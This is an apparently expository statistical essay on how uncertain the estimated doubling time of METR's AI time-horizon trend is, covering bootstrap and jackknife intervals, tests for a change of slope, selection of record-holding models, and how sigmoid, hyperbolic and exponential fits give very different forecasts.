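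Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days from 12 frontier models. With an R-squared of 0.96, the slope has a standard error of 6.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is about 181 to 242 days. With an R-squared of 0.98, the interval would be 188 to 230 days.

### From slopes to doubling times

The t interval is symmetric around the slope. The doubling time is one divided by the slope, so its interval extends further above the estimate than below it. For the six AI models, the estimate is 153 days, and the interval extends 24 days below it and 34 days above. For the five models without GPT-4, the estimate is 118 days, and the interval extends 42 days below it and 139 days above.

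This gets worse as the slope becomes less precise. As the lower limit of the slope approaches zero, the upper limit of the doubling time goes to infinity. Once the lower limit of the slope is negative, the data are compatible with no growth, which is why the last column of the table has no upper limit.

Some researchers give the doubling time a symmetrical interval by treating its percentage error as approximately equal to the slope's. With six AI models this is only slightly inaccurate, giving 125 to 181 days. With five it gives 54 to 182 days, which excludes slow growth rates that are consistent with the data and includes fast ones that aren't. Calculating the limits for the slope first and then converting them to doubling times is safer.

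When the same intervals are expressed as growth per year, they extend further above the estimate than below it. A fit to six AI models gives growth by a factor of 5.3 a year, with an interval of 3.9 to 7.1, and a fit to five gives 8.6, with an interval of 2.7 to 27. The choice of unit therefore affects whether a reader finds it easier to imagine unexpectedly fast or unexpectedly slow growth.

Kwa and colleagues at METR give a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for their 207-day doubling time. Contrary to the pattern above, this interval extends further on the fast side. They did not use the t formula, and their method doesn't have to produce a symmetrical interval for the slope.

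### What METR resampled

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by refitting to many resampled copies of the data. Kwa and colleagues used a hierarchical bootstrap with three levels. They drew task families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, all at random with replacement. Each resample gave a new set of horizons, and the trend line fitted to them gave a new doubling time. The middle 95% of the doubling times from 10,000 resamples formed the interval. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says that reproducing the analysis takes something like 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the intervals.

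All 10,000 copies contain the same 12 AI models, and only the heights of their dots change. So the interval of 166 to 240 days indicates how much the doubling time might change if METR measured those models on other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't cover how much the trend might have differed with another dozen releases, which the scatter-based interval of 181 to 242 days is meant to capture.

METR has since changed part of its task set, which provides a partial check on the interval. For AI models released since 2023, the original tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. The enlarged set gave 131 days, just inside that interval. METR doesn't consider this much of a success, because the two sets share many tasks, while the interval describes the variation expected with an entirely new set. It suspects that the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution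 of difficulty, which a bootstrap can't account for because it only resamples the existing tasks.

Kwa and colleagues also resampled the AI models in the sensitivity analysis of their forecast. They reported the results as dates, not doubling times, so their headline interval is still the one calculated with a fixed list of models.

The bootstrap, which resamples the AI models with replacement, works poorly when there are only a handful. Six AI models can be drawn in only 462 combinations, and GPT-4 is missing from a third of all draws. The bootstrap would therefore mix slopes from two rather different data sets, one that covers 32 months with GPT-4 and one that covers nine months without it.

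Bootstraps with few independent units also tend to give intervals that are too narrow. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, simulates a study of 16 workers who each do 15 tasks. Resampling single tasks gave nominal 95% intervals that covered the true value only 88% of the time, because one worker's tasks resemble each other. Resampling whole workers raised the coverage to 91%, and only a jackknife with t multipliers reached 95%.

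A jackknife leaves out one data point at a time and calculates the standard error from how much the estimate changes. For the teaching sample, leaving out any one of the five AI models from 2025 gives a doubling time between 151 and 155 days, and leaving out GPT-4 gives 118 days. The jackknife standard error is almost four times the ordinary one. With the multiplier for five degrees of freedom, 2.57, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 93 to 427 days.

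That is probably too pessimistic, because it depends almost entirely on one deletion, and METR's interval for GPT-4 is not much wider on a log scale than its intervals for the other models. But the ordinary interval of 129 to 187 days relies on the assumption that GPT-4 deviates from the trend no more than AI models released two years later do, and a single point from 2023 is not enough to confirm that.

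### Why a slope can be better known than any point on the line

METR's intervals for individual models' horizons are much wider than its interval for the trend. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is 11 times the lower bound, a difference of three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every 207 days. In METR's note on limitations, one of the paper's main authors writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that earlier AI models typically had error bars of a factor of two in each direction.

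Kwa and colleagues attribute the contrast to errors that all AI models share, which shift the fitted line up or down without changing its slope. Each error is the sum of a part u that is the same for all AI models and a part v that is not. In the formula for the slope, u contributes Σ (x − x̄)·u, which is zero because the deviations from the average date sum to zero, so only the v parts affect the slope.

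AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The success rates of two models across tasks had a correlation of about 0.7 on average. This is partly because long tasks are harder for all models, but a correlation of 0.38 remained after Kwa and colleagues adjusted for task length.

METR's comparison of its old and new testing software shows roughly how much this matters. On the same tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software (49 to 171) and 78 minutes with the new (39 to 150). The intervals overlap almost completely. But when METR compared the scores task by task, which removes task difficulty from the comparison, o3 did better with the old software by a statistically significant margin.

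The teaching sample is also consistent with METR's argument. METR's intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.47 doublings for each horizon. If the measurement errors were independent, the residuals should have a larger spread than the 0.34 doublings observed. With only six points, though, the small spread could easily be due to chance.

If a bootstrap gives all AI models the same draw of tasks, a draw of hard tasks lowers every horizon at once and hardly affects the slope, but the errors no longer cancel in the slope if each AI model gets its own draw. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, uses separate draws. It draws a horizon for each of ten AI models, fits a line and repeats this 10,000 times, which gives a doubling time of 4.8 months with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8.

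The same procedure applied to the six AI models in the teaching sample, with METR's intervals as the source of error, gives roughly 127 to 191 days. This nearly matches the t interval, but only by coincidence. According to METR's March 2026 analysis, the bootstrap for horizons runs independently for each AI model. If the trend interval comes from the same independent draws, it overstates the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks.

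### Errors that only some AI models share

Errors that differ between early and late AI models do not cancel. There is reason to expect such errors, because GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks of a few minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's mainly on tasks of several hours. If METR's hour-long tasks suit AI models unusually well, the estimated horizons of 2025 models will all be too long, but GPT-4's will not.

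The ordinary standard error leaves out most of this. Suppose half of the error variance of the five AI models from 2025 comes from a shared source, and GPT-4's error is independent of that source. The true standard error is then about 1.6 times the one the formula gives. Part of the difference arises because the shared errors push the slope in the same direction. The larger part arises because the line passes through the five points at the wrong height, which makes the residuals too small. Widening the interval accordingly would change it from 129–187 days to roughly 118–215 days.

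All three OpenAI models in the sample lie above the line, and two of the three Anthropic models lie below it. This pattern is consistent with models from the same developer sharing errors, but three models from each developer are too few to prove it. The t formula treats the six models' errors as independent whether or not they are.

### Human task times and the success curve

METR's bootstrap treats the length of each task as known, but resampling the data does not remove errors in the human times. METR's analysis of March 2026 estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates used where human times are missing fall within a factor of 4.

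Kwa and colleagues added random noise to the task lengths and found little effect on the trend. This is plausible for the long record, since independent errors in many tasks average out. METR's later analysis suggests that errors in task lengths matter more for the newest AI models. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, which inflates horizons near the top of the range. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction was small for AI models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by 25 to 40%. METR stresses how uncertain this estimate is and says it cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60% for frontier models.

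The fit to the teaching sample is much more sensitive to a correction in the last point alone when GPT-4 is left out. Lowering Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% lengthens the doubling time from 118 to 149 days without GPT-4, but only from 153 to 158 days with all six AI models.

In its note on limitations, METR makes a similar distinction for systematic errors, which distort a short trend more than a long one. Its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two and its shortest not at all, the long-run slope would be off by about one part in 13. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled only 2.4 times, so the same error would account for two fifths of the measured growth. According to the note, METR's Tom Cunningham warned that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress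 sped up in 2025, since most of the long tasks have no measured human completion times.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses human times predicted by four AI models, because nobody has timed people on its tasks. The author's own predictions for three tasks were lower than the models' by a factor of 3 at the easiest score threshold and a factor of 8 at the hardest. Recalibrating to his predictions raised the doubling time from 4.8 to 5.7 months, almost to the upper limit of the original interval.

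Other conclusions from METR's data also depend on its figures for how long tasks take humans. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examined whether AI models become more likely to fail as a task goes on. For METR's enlarged task set, the answer depended on how METR had obtained those figures.

The bootstrap also assumes that the success curve is logistic. METR tried several alternatives, and for recent AI models the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the changed results were better than the real ones. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% mark later. The bootstrap also could not reveal the regularisation mistake that METR corrected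 in March 2026, which changed recent horizons by up to 20%, because every resampled fit contained it.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions, and most alternatives stayed within its published intervals for single horizons. This is less reassuring for the slope, because those intervals are very wide and most of the alternatives shift the horizons of recent AI models in the same direction, which changes the slope.

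### A Bayesian interval

Estimating everything in one step avoids some of these problems. Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits one statistical model to all of METR's successes and failures. Each task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes humans, plus a random deviation, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. Each AI model has an ability, and these abilities follow a trend over time. If that trend is a straight line, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data, the assumptions and what the analyst considered plausible beforehand.

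In days, this is about 131, with an interval of 113 to 155. METR's two-step method gives 131 days for AI models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161. The agreement suggests that METR's estimate does not depend much on separating the measurement of horizons from the fitting of the line. It is little evidence about errors in the human times, because both analyses take those times as given. Moss warns that his intervals are too narrow for this reason. He had only the average time for each task, not the individual attempts, and thinks the omission "could be a big deal". His interval also assumes a straight line, one of four shapes he found to fit the data about equally well.

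### What the interval refers to

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples if its assumptions held. For a trend in AI models, the true value is the growth rate over the sample period. METR's interval of 166 to 240 days is for the average doubling time from 2019 to 2025 on tasks like METR's, assuming growth was exponential throughout.

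The original interval could still be right about the average doubling time over the six years, but it does not limit the pace within shorter stretches of that period or after it. With the enlarged task set, METR's estimate for the whole period was 196 days, well inside the original interval. The estimates for AI models since 2023 and since 2024 were 131 and 89 days, both far outside it. METR's January 2026 comparison gives no interval for the 89-day estimate, although it covers the shortest of the three periods, where an interval is most needed by the arithmetic of this section.

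## How the choice of AI models, dates and measure changes the slope

METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days come from the same method and largely the same data. They differ in the year in which the line begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the results for both its original and its enlarged set of tasks, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Line begins in | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged tasks | Growth per year, enlarged tasks |
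|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Starting with the same AI model today, forecasts for next year based on the top and bottom rows will differ by a factor of almost five.

The three rows are not independent estimates, because all three include every AI model from 2024 onwards. If the doubling time has averaged 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023, a single straight line does not fully describe the trend. Either the doubling time was longer than 196 days before 2023, or the line shifted in some other way.

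The top row is the same for both sets of tasks mostly because the earliest AI models have a large influence on the slope (high leverage) and their values didn't change. METR didn't re-measure any AI model from before 2023, so the "enlarged" line since 2019 still uses the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The match is therefore weak evidence that the trend is stable. METR notes that the points now lie slightly farther from a straight line.

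The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days partly because METR used somewhat different AI models in the two fits. The six AI models in the worked example avoid this problem because they have horizons on both sets of tasks. Their doubling time is 182 days on the original tasks and 153 on the enlarged set. Nearly all of the difference is due to GPT-4, the oldest of the six, whose horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. Without GPT-4, the doubling times are 122 and 118 days, so the estimated pace within 2025 hardly changed.

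### How METR chose 2019

Before METR published its first trend, it found that its exploratory estimate of the doubling time depended on the start date. Removing the two AI models from 2023, both versions of GPT-4, cut the estimate from about six months to about three. Kwa and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from such data would not be robust, so they extended the record back to GPT-2.

A longer record gives a more precise slope, but if the pace changed, that slope may describe neither the early years nor the recent ones. Kwa and colleagues checked for this by fitting a trend to the AI models from 2023 to 2025, without the short tasks. The doubling time was 172 days, compared with 207 for the whole period, and they considered the difference within the margin of error.

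The newest AI model in the sample, o3, was above the long-run line (p = 0.006), which hinted at faster growth, but this evidence is slightly weaker than it looks. If any of the 12 frontier models could have attracted attention by being far from the line, the chance that at least one would have a p-value this low is about 7%. This correction is arguably too harsh, because there was a good reason to look at the newest model in particular. A single high point also can't show whether the growth rate rose or o3 was a one-off jump.

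The sample from 2024 and 2025 contained only seven frontier models, and Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in a trend fitted to them alone. They called for a formal test of whether the slope changed in 2024.

### Testing for a change of slope

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It requires a suspected date of change, chosen in advance. The analyst fits one line to all n points and notes the sum of squared residuals, S. Then the analyst fits separate lines to the points before and after the date, with sums S₁ and S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

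F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/2] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 4)]

The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, and n − 4 is the number of points minus the four coefficients estimated. If nothing changed and the usual assumptions about errors hold, F is around 1, and in a large sample it exceeds 3.0 only 5% of the time.

In the teaching sample, the natural place for a break is the long gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only GPT-4 lies before the gap, and a line can't be fitted to one point. Chow's variant for such cases tests whether that point is too far from the line through the others. GPT-4 is 1.7 doublings above the line through the five AI models from 2025, extended back to March 2023. The standard error of that distance is 1.25 doublings, so the ratio is 1.4. With so few points, the ratio would have to reach 3.2 to be significant. Dropping GPT-4 shortened the doubling time from 153 to 118 days, but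 that is no evidence that growth sped up.

The threshold of 3.0 is valid only if the analyst picked the date without looking at the data. People usually notice a bend in a chart and then test for a break there. Random scatter makes even a series with a constant slope seem to bend somewhere, and the analyst picks the date where it bends most. This amounts to computing F for every possible date and reporting the largest value. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993), the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how large that maximum tends to be when there is no break. If the search covers the middle 70% of the sample, the 5% threshold rises from 3.0 to about 5.9, or from 3.8 to almost 9 if only one coefficient can change. These values are for large samples and explanatory variables without a trend, so they are only a rough guide for a dozen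 AI models plotted against time.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI has made the best-known claim of a break in the trend. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The index can be fitted without taking logarithms, because a straight line means a constant number of points per year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives rates of about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 after it.

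Epoch AI published the scores behind the claim, so it's possible to check it. From December 2021 to November 2025, 17 AI models set a new record on the index, from DeepMind's Gopher with 104 points to Gemini 3 Pro with 154. Here are four ways to fit those 17 points:

| Fit | Points per year before the break | Points per year after | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 10.9 | 10.9 | 237 |
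| Two lines that meet on 1 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.4 | 139 |
| Two separate lines, break on 1 April 2024 | 9.0 | 15.9 | 135 |
| Two separate lines, break between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 14.6 | 16.0 | 87 |

The second row closely matches Epoch AI's result. The later slope is 86% higher than the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 23% to 188% if we treat the date of the break as known. So the index probably rose faster after April 2024 than it had on average before, but "almost twice as fast" is a rough estimate, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.9.

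Whether the break passes a test depends partly on how its date was chosen. For two separate lines with a break in April 2024, F is 4.9. With 17 points, that is above the threshold of 3.8 for a date fixed in advance, but below Andrews' threshold of 5.9 for a date chosen from the data. If the lines have to meet, only one coefficient changes, and F is 9.9, just above Andrews' threshold of almost 9 for that case.

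The last row of the table casts more doubt on the claim. The best-fitting break in the series comes earlier, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and its F of 11.2 is well above even the stricter threshold. The level changes at this break, but the slopes on the two sides are nearly the same. The record rose by 22 points in the 15 months up to GPT-4, then by less than one point in almost a year, and then by about 16 points a year. On this reading, the frontier stalled in 2023 and then resumed its earlier pace, rather than accelerating in 2024, and the early period looks slow because the line fitted to it includes the stalled year.

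This reading isn't very reliable either, because the early slope of 14.6 points a year rests on five AI models, four of them released within about three months. Its 95% interval runs from 1 to 28 points a year. Epoch AI urges caution with scores from before 2023, and its interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133 points, wide enough to contain the whole stall. The data rule out a single straight line fairly convincingly, but we can't tell from them whether earlier progress was slow and steady or fast and interrupted.

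METR's data for 2023 are just as ambiguous. On the enlarged set of tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes, which is almost no growth. On the original tasks, their horizons were 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, which would mean a doubling time of about a year. If horizons really did barely grow in 2023, that would partly explain why a line starting in 2024 is so much steeper than one starting in 2023.

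Epoch AI also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024, and regards it as consistent with its own result. A piecewise fit in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* instead puts the start of the faster trend around February or March 2024. To explain the change, Epoch AI points to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024. That timing fits a break in October, but it doesn't fit one in April very well, and it doesn't fit one in February.

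Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several curves by cross-validation, fitting each to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. This analysis doesn't depend on a break date in the same way. On three of four measures, it found strong evidence of faster progress than a single line from 2023 onwards would imply. The best description across the three gave reasoning models their own line, with a one-off jump up from the line for other models and a slope two to three times as steep. Cross-validation is a better safeguard against overfitting than a high R-squared. But the comparison starts in 2023, so the nearly flat year after GPT-4 again makes up much of the baseline.

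Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that two measures with a similar bend corroborate each other. Benchmarks and AI models influence each other's development, so both measures may share an artefact. For instance, if companies began in 2024 to train their AI models heavily on coding and mathematics, METR's horizon and an index built from many coding and mathematics tests would both rise faster, even if other abilities didn't improve any faster. This argument seems plausible, and it means that the agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be, though it doesn't show that the acceleration was an artefact.

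Epoch AI acknowledges another limitation in its research on the index. It looked for a single break, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

### Keeping only the record-holders

Epoch AI's claim and many charts of METR's data use only AI models that set a record. Dror Poleg, for example, plots the running maximum of METR's horizons, the highest value measured up to each date. This is sensible because companies release many small, cheap AI models that nobody expects to advance the frontier, and a trend that included them would not measure progress at the frontier.

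A running maximum can never fall, so a chart of it cannot show a setback. In the teaching sample, a chart of records would omit Claude Opus 4 because it has a shorter horizon than o3, which came out five weeks earlier. Using only the records makes little difference in this sample, changing the doubling time from 153 to 151 days.

The larger problem is that records favour lucky measurements. Suppose five companies release AI models with exactly the same true horizon, and METR measures each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.47 doublings, roughly what its intervals imply. The highest of five such measurements exceeds the truth by 1.16 standard deviations on average, or 0.55 doublings. The record would be about 45% too high, although each measurement is unbiased. (Since part of the error is common to all AI models and can't favour one over another, the true figure should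 be smaller.)

If this bias is constant over time, it raises the line without changing the slope, but if the number of contenders grows, it steepens the slope. With one serious contender at the start of a two-year period and five at the end, the bias would grow from zero to 0.55 doublings, and the fit would give a doubling time of about 119 days when the true one is 131 days.

An inflated record also hides real progress for a while, because later AI models have to exceed the inflated score rather than the record holder's true ability. GPT-4 may be an example on Epoch AI's index, where the March 2023 version scored 125.8 points and the June version scored 121.9. The running maximum includes only the March score. If the June score were used instead, the slope up to GPT-4 would be about 11 points a year instead of 14.6, and the stall that followed would be shorter.

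### Filters that are easy to miss

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extrapolate METR's data to 2030 and conclude that AI will by then be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4. Their chart shows 32 AI models, but the line on it is based on only the 10 with "gpt" in their names. They disclose this selection only in their description of the methods.

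That rule selects AI models by how their names are spelled. It excludes every model from Anthropic and xAI, OpenAI's own o1 and o3, and GPT-3, because METR lists it as davinci-002. It keeps OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scores ten points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but excludes Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released on the same day as gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In the teaching sample, the rule would keep only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the line through those two points would have an R-squared of 1 and a doubling time of 148 days.

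The filter seems to have made little difference. O'Neill and colleagues report a doubling time of about 7 months for the 10 AI models and 6.8 months (6.0 to 7.8) for all 32. The two estimates are probably close because both samples include GPT-2, which has a strong influence on the slope. The 6.8 months also agree with the 204 days that Kwa and colleagues found for frontier models at the same 80% success rate. The choice of AI models therefore hardly matters over a period of six years, provided that one of them is very old, but it could matter a great deal over two years.

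O'Neill and colleagues used a second filter in the same paper when they compared the growth of different aspects of AI. They fitted exponential trends to 298 variables and kept the 158 that had an R-squared of at least 0.5, a positive doubling time and a confidence interval narrower than twice the doubling time. They then chose 12 of these for their chart. The condition on the interval is the same as requiring the slope's margin of error to be less than 62% of the slope, so of two variables with equally scattered data over equally long periods, the one that grows faster is more likely to pass. The chart is good evidence that some aspects of AI grow exponentially, but it can't show how common this is, and it will tend to make growth look faster than it was across all 298 variables.

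### Changing the measure

The slope also depends on the measure, though some changes to the measure barely affect it. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% gives much shorter horizons but almost the same doubling time, 204 days compared with 207.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, and found a doubling time of only about 70 days. They used six AI models, from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to o1. Fitting a line to the same six models' horizons on METR's own tasks gives a doubling time of about 155 days, so the choice of AI models and dates can't explain the gap.

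Errors in the estimated task lengths probably explain why progress appears more than twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified as on METR's tasks. Annotators sorted the SWE-bench Verified tasks into four time bands. Kwa and colleagues assumed a length of 3.9 minutes for tasks in the shortest band, under 15 minutes. When they had people attempt four of these tasks, the times ranged from 8 to 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. The estimates were about right for two tasks in the band from one to four hours. If the easy tasks take much longer than their labels suggest, weak AI models get horizons that are far too short, while strong ones are hardly affected. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, whereas o1 has horizons of 39 and 51 minutes.

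Nguyen and Fithian raise a subtler problem with METR's own scale. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, replacing the logarithm of human time in the success curve with a flexible function f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is an AI model's ability, β is the same for all models, and f converts human time into difficulty. The function f can take any shape, as long as difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. A more elaborate version also lets individual tasks and families of tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests. Both versions predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy that Nguyen and Fithian used, though many of the differences were small compared with their uncertainty.

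The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so multiplying the time horizon by a given factor does not always represent the same improvement.

This affects the comparison of start dates, because the lines that begin in 2023 and 2024 both start in the flat part. These early horizons are also hard to estimate precisely, because AI models of similar ability can have very different horizons in that part. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

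They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, and one of their results supports it. When they plotted the abilities α, rescaled to METR's axis, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons (R-squared 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizons did. Because METR's straight-line assumption ignores the flat stretch, its chart seems to track general ability on these tasks quite well. The chart may be less accurate for the quantity on its axis, the length in minutes of the tasks that an AI model can do. A steady slope is still evidence of steady progress, but a statement such as "the horizon rose from 4 to 15 minutes" shouldn't be taken too literally.

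The choice of tasks matters most for the newest AI models. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most AI models' horizons by 5 to 10%. But in March 2026, METR found that leaving them out lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. The difference is about three months of progress at one doubling every 131 days, and it affects the last point on the chart, where a change alters the slope of a short trend most.

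The regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. A penalty on steep success curves made all the curves slightly too shallow. This lengthened the horizons of strong AI models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, so the trend tended to be too steep.

The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If that reduction grew evenly from zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time in the teaching sample would rise from 153 to 158 days with GPT-4, and from 118 to 137 days without it. METR's later fits, as Poleg lists them, give doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, slightly less than in January. But these fits also include newer AI models, so they don't show how much the correction alone changed the slope.

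## How the choice of curve changes the forecast

Every slope so far comes from a straight line in logarithms. Other curves run just as close to the measured horizons and lead to very different places afterwards. With t for the date and h for the time horizon, these are the main rivals:

| Curve | Equation | Growth rate | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | h = h₀ · e^(rt) | r | Doubles at the same pace forever |
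| Sigmoid | h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m))) | r · (1 − h/K) | Levels off at the ceiling K |
| Hyperbola | h = A / (t₁ − t)^q | q / (t₁ − t) | Reaches infinity at the date t₁ |
| Quadratic in logs | log₂ h = a + bt + ct² | proportional to b + 2ct | Speeds up if c is positive, peaks and falls if c is negative |

The sigmoid has the same S-shape as the curve METR uses for success rates, but here it is a function of time instead of task length. It is steepest at its inflection point, which comes at the date m, when h is half of K.

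### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

Write E for the exponential K · e^(r(t−m)). Multiplying the top and bottom of the sigmoid's equation by e^(r(t−m)) gives

h = E / (1 + E/K) = E · (1 − h/K)

The sigmoid is therefore below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has already reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below, and at 10% it is 10% below. Even at the inflection point, where it grows fastest in minutes per day, the sigmoid is only one doubling below the exponential.

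The six AI models in the worked example typically deviate from the fitted line by a factor of 1.27, which is 21% for a model below the line. A sigmoid would fall that far below the exponential it initially follows only when it had reached 21% of its ceiling, about ten months before its inflection point if the doubling time is 153 days. A single point that far below the line would not be evidence of a sigmoid, because deviations of that size are typical even among the models used to fit the line.

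The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. At Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the sigmoid would be 5% below the exponential if the ceiling were 100 hours, and a few thousandths of a percent below if it were 100 years. METR's interval for that AI model runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is much wider than either gap.

A hyperbola can also look like an exponential, because its growth rate, q/(t₁ − t), hardly changes while t₁ is far off. If q and t₁ grow in proportion, with q/t₁ fixed at r, the hyperbola approaches an exponential, since (1 − rt/q)^(−q) tends to e^(rt) as q grows.

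### Fitting minutes or fitting logarithms

Whether the curve is fitted to minutes or to their logarithms affects the curve itself as well as R-squared. Least squares on minutes mostly fits the newest AI models, while least squares on logarithms gives equal percentage errors equal weight.

An online analysis that appeared shortly after METR measured GPT-5 shows what can go wrong. Its author compared a hyperbola with an exponential, found that the hyperbola had much the smaller squared error, and concluded that the horizon might reach infinity within months. A reader checked the code. The hyperbola had been through least squares on the raw horizons, and the exponential through least squares on their logarithms, but the analysis judged both by their errors on the raw scale. The reader then fitted both curves both ways, with these total squared errors on the raw scale:

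| Curve | Fitted to raw horizons | Fitted to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.11 | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola with q = 2 | 0.21 | 6.9 |

The original analysis had compared 0.21 with 1.29, but within either column the exponential fits better. The analyst who fitted the hyperbola accepted the correction. The original analysis also contained a warning sign, because the hyperbola's error kept falling as q rose, up to q = 40, and a hyperbola with such a large q is close to an exponential. With q = 1, the fitted curve reached infinity on 6 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 18 days later with a horizon of about five hours.

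The next table shows five fits to the six AI models in the teaching sample, extended to 24 November 2026. Sums of squared errors can be compared only between rows with the same scale.

| Curve | Scale of the fit | Sum of squared errors | Horizon on 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | logarithms | 0.47 | 25 hours |
| Quadratic in logs | logarithms | 0.31 | 69 hours |
| Hyperbola with q = 2 | logarithms | 2.38 | infinite since April 2026 |
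| Exponential | minutes | 2,090 | 36 hours |
| Sigmoid | minutes | 1,390 | 7 hours |

The hyperbola fits badly enough to discard. The other four curves all fit reasonably well, but their forecasts differ by a factor of ten after one year.

The sigmoid in the last row has its inflection in early August 2025 and a ceiling of just under 7 hours. It puts GPT-4's horizon at about two seconds, whereas METR measured three and a half minutes. An error of two orders of magnitude ought to disqualify a curve, but this error is only about 3.5 minutes, so it adds just 12 to a sum of squared errors of 1,390.

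A sigmoid fitted to the raw data for the six AI models has an inflection in August 2025, but fitting the same type of curve to the logarithms gives no inflection. The points bend slightly upwards on a log scale, so any finite ceiling makes the fit worse, and the best sigmoid has an infinitely high ceiling.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

This may explain a disagreement over METR's data. According to Ge and colleagues, METR claimed that a sigmoid fitted to its horizons has an inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own sigmoid to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and got an inflection on 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote the paper. Their fit minimises squared error in minutes. Fitting the logarithms of the horizons instead could easily have put the inflection much later.

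Ge and colleagues concede that it is unfair to compare their sigmoid's mean squared error of 27 with the 340 of METR's exponential. Their result for a more elaborate exponential shows how unfair it is. That curve includes METR's as a limiting case, so it should be able to match METR's on any measure, but its mean squared error is 2,875, more than eight times as large. They estimated it from the successes and failures of individual runs, so the gap reflects the fitting procedure and is little evidence about the shape of progress.

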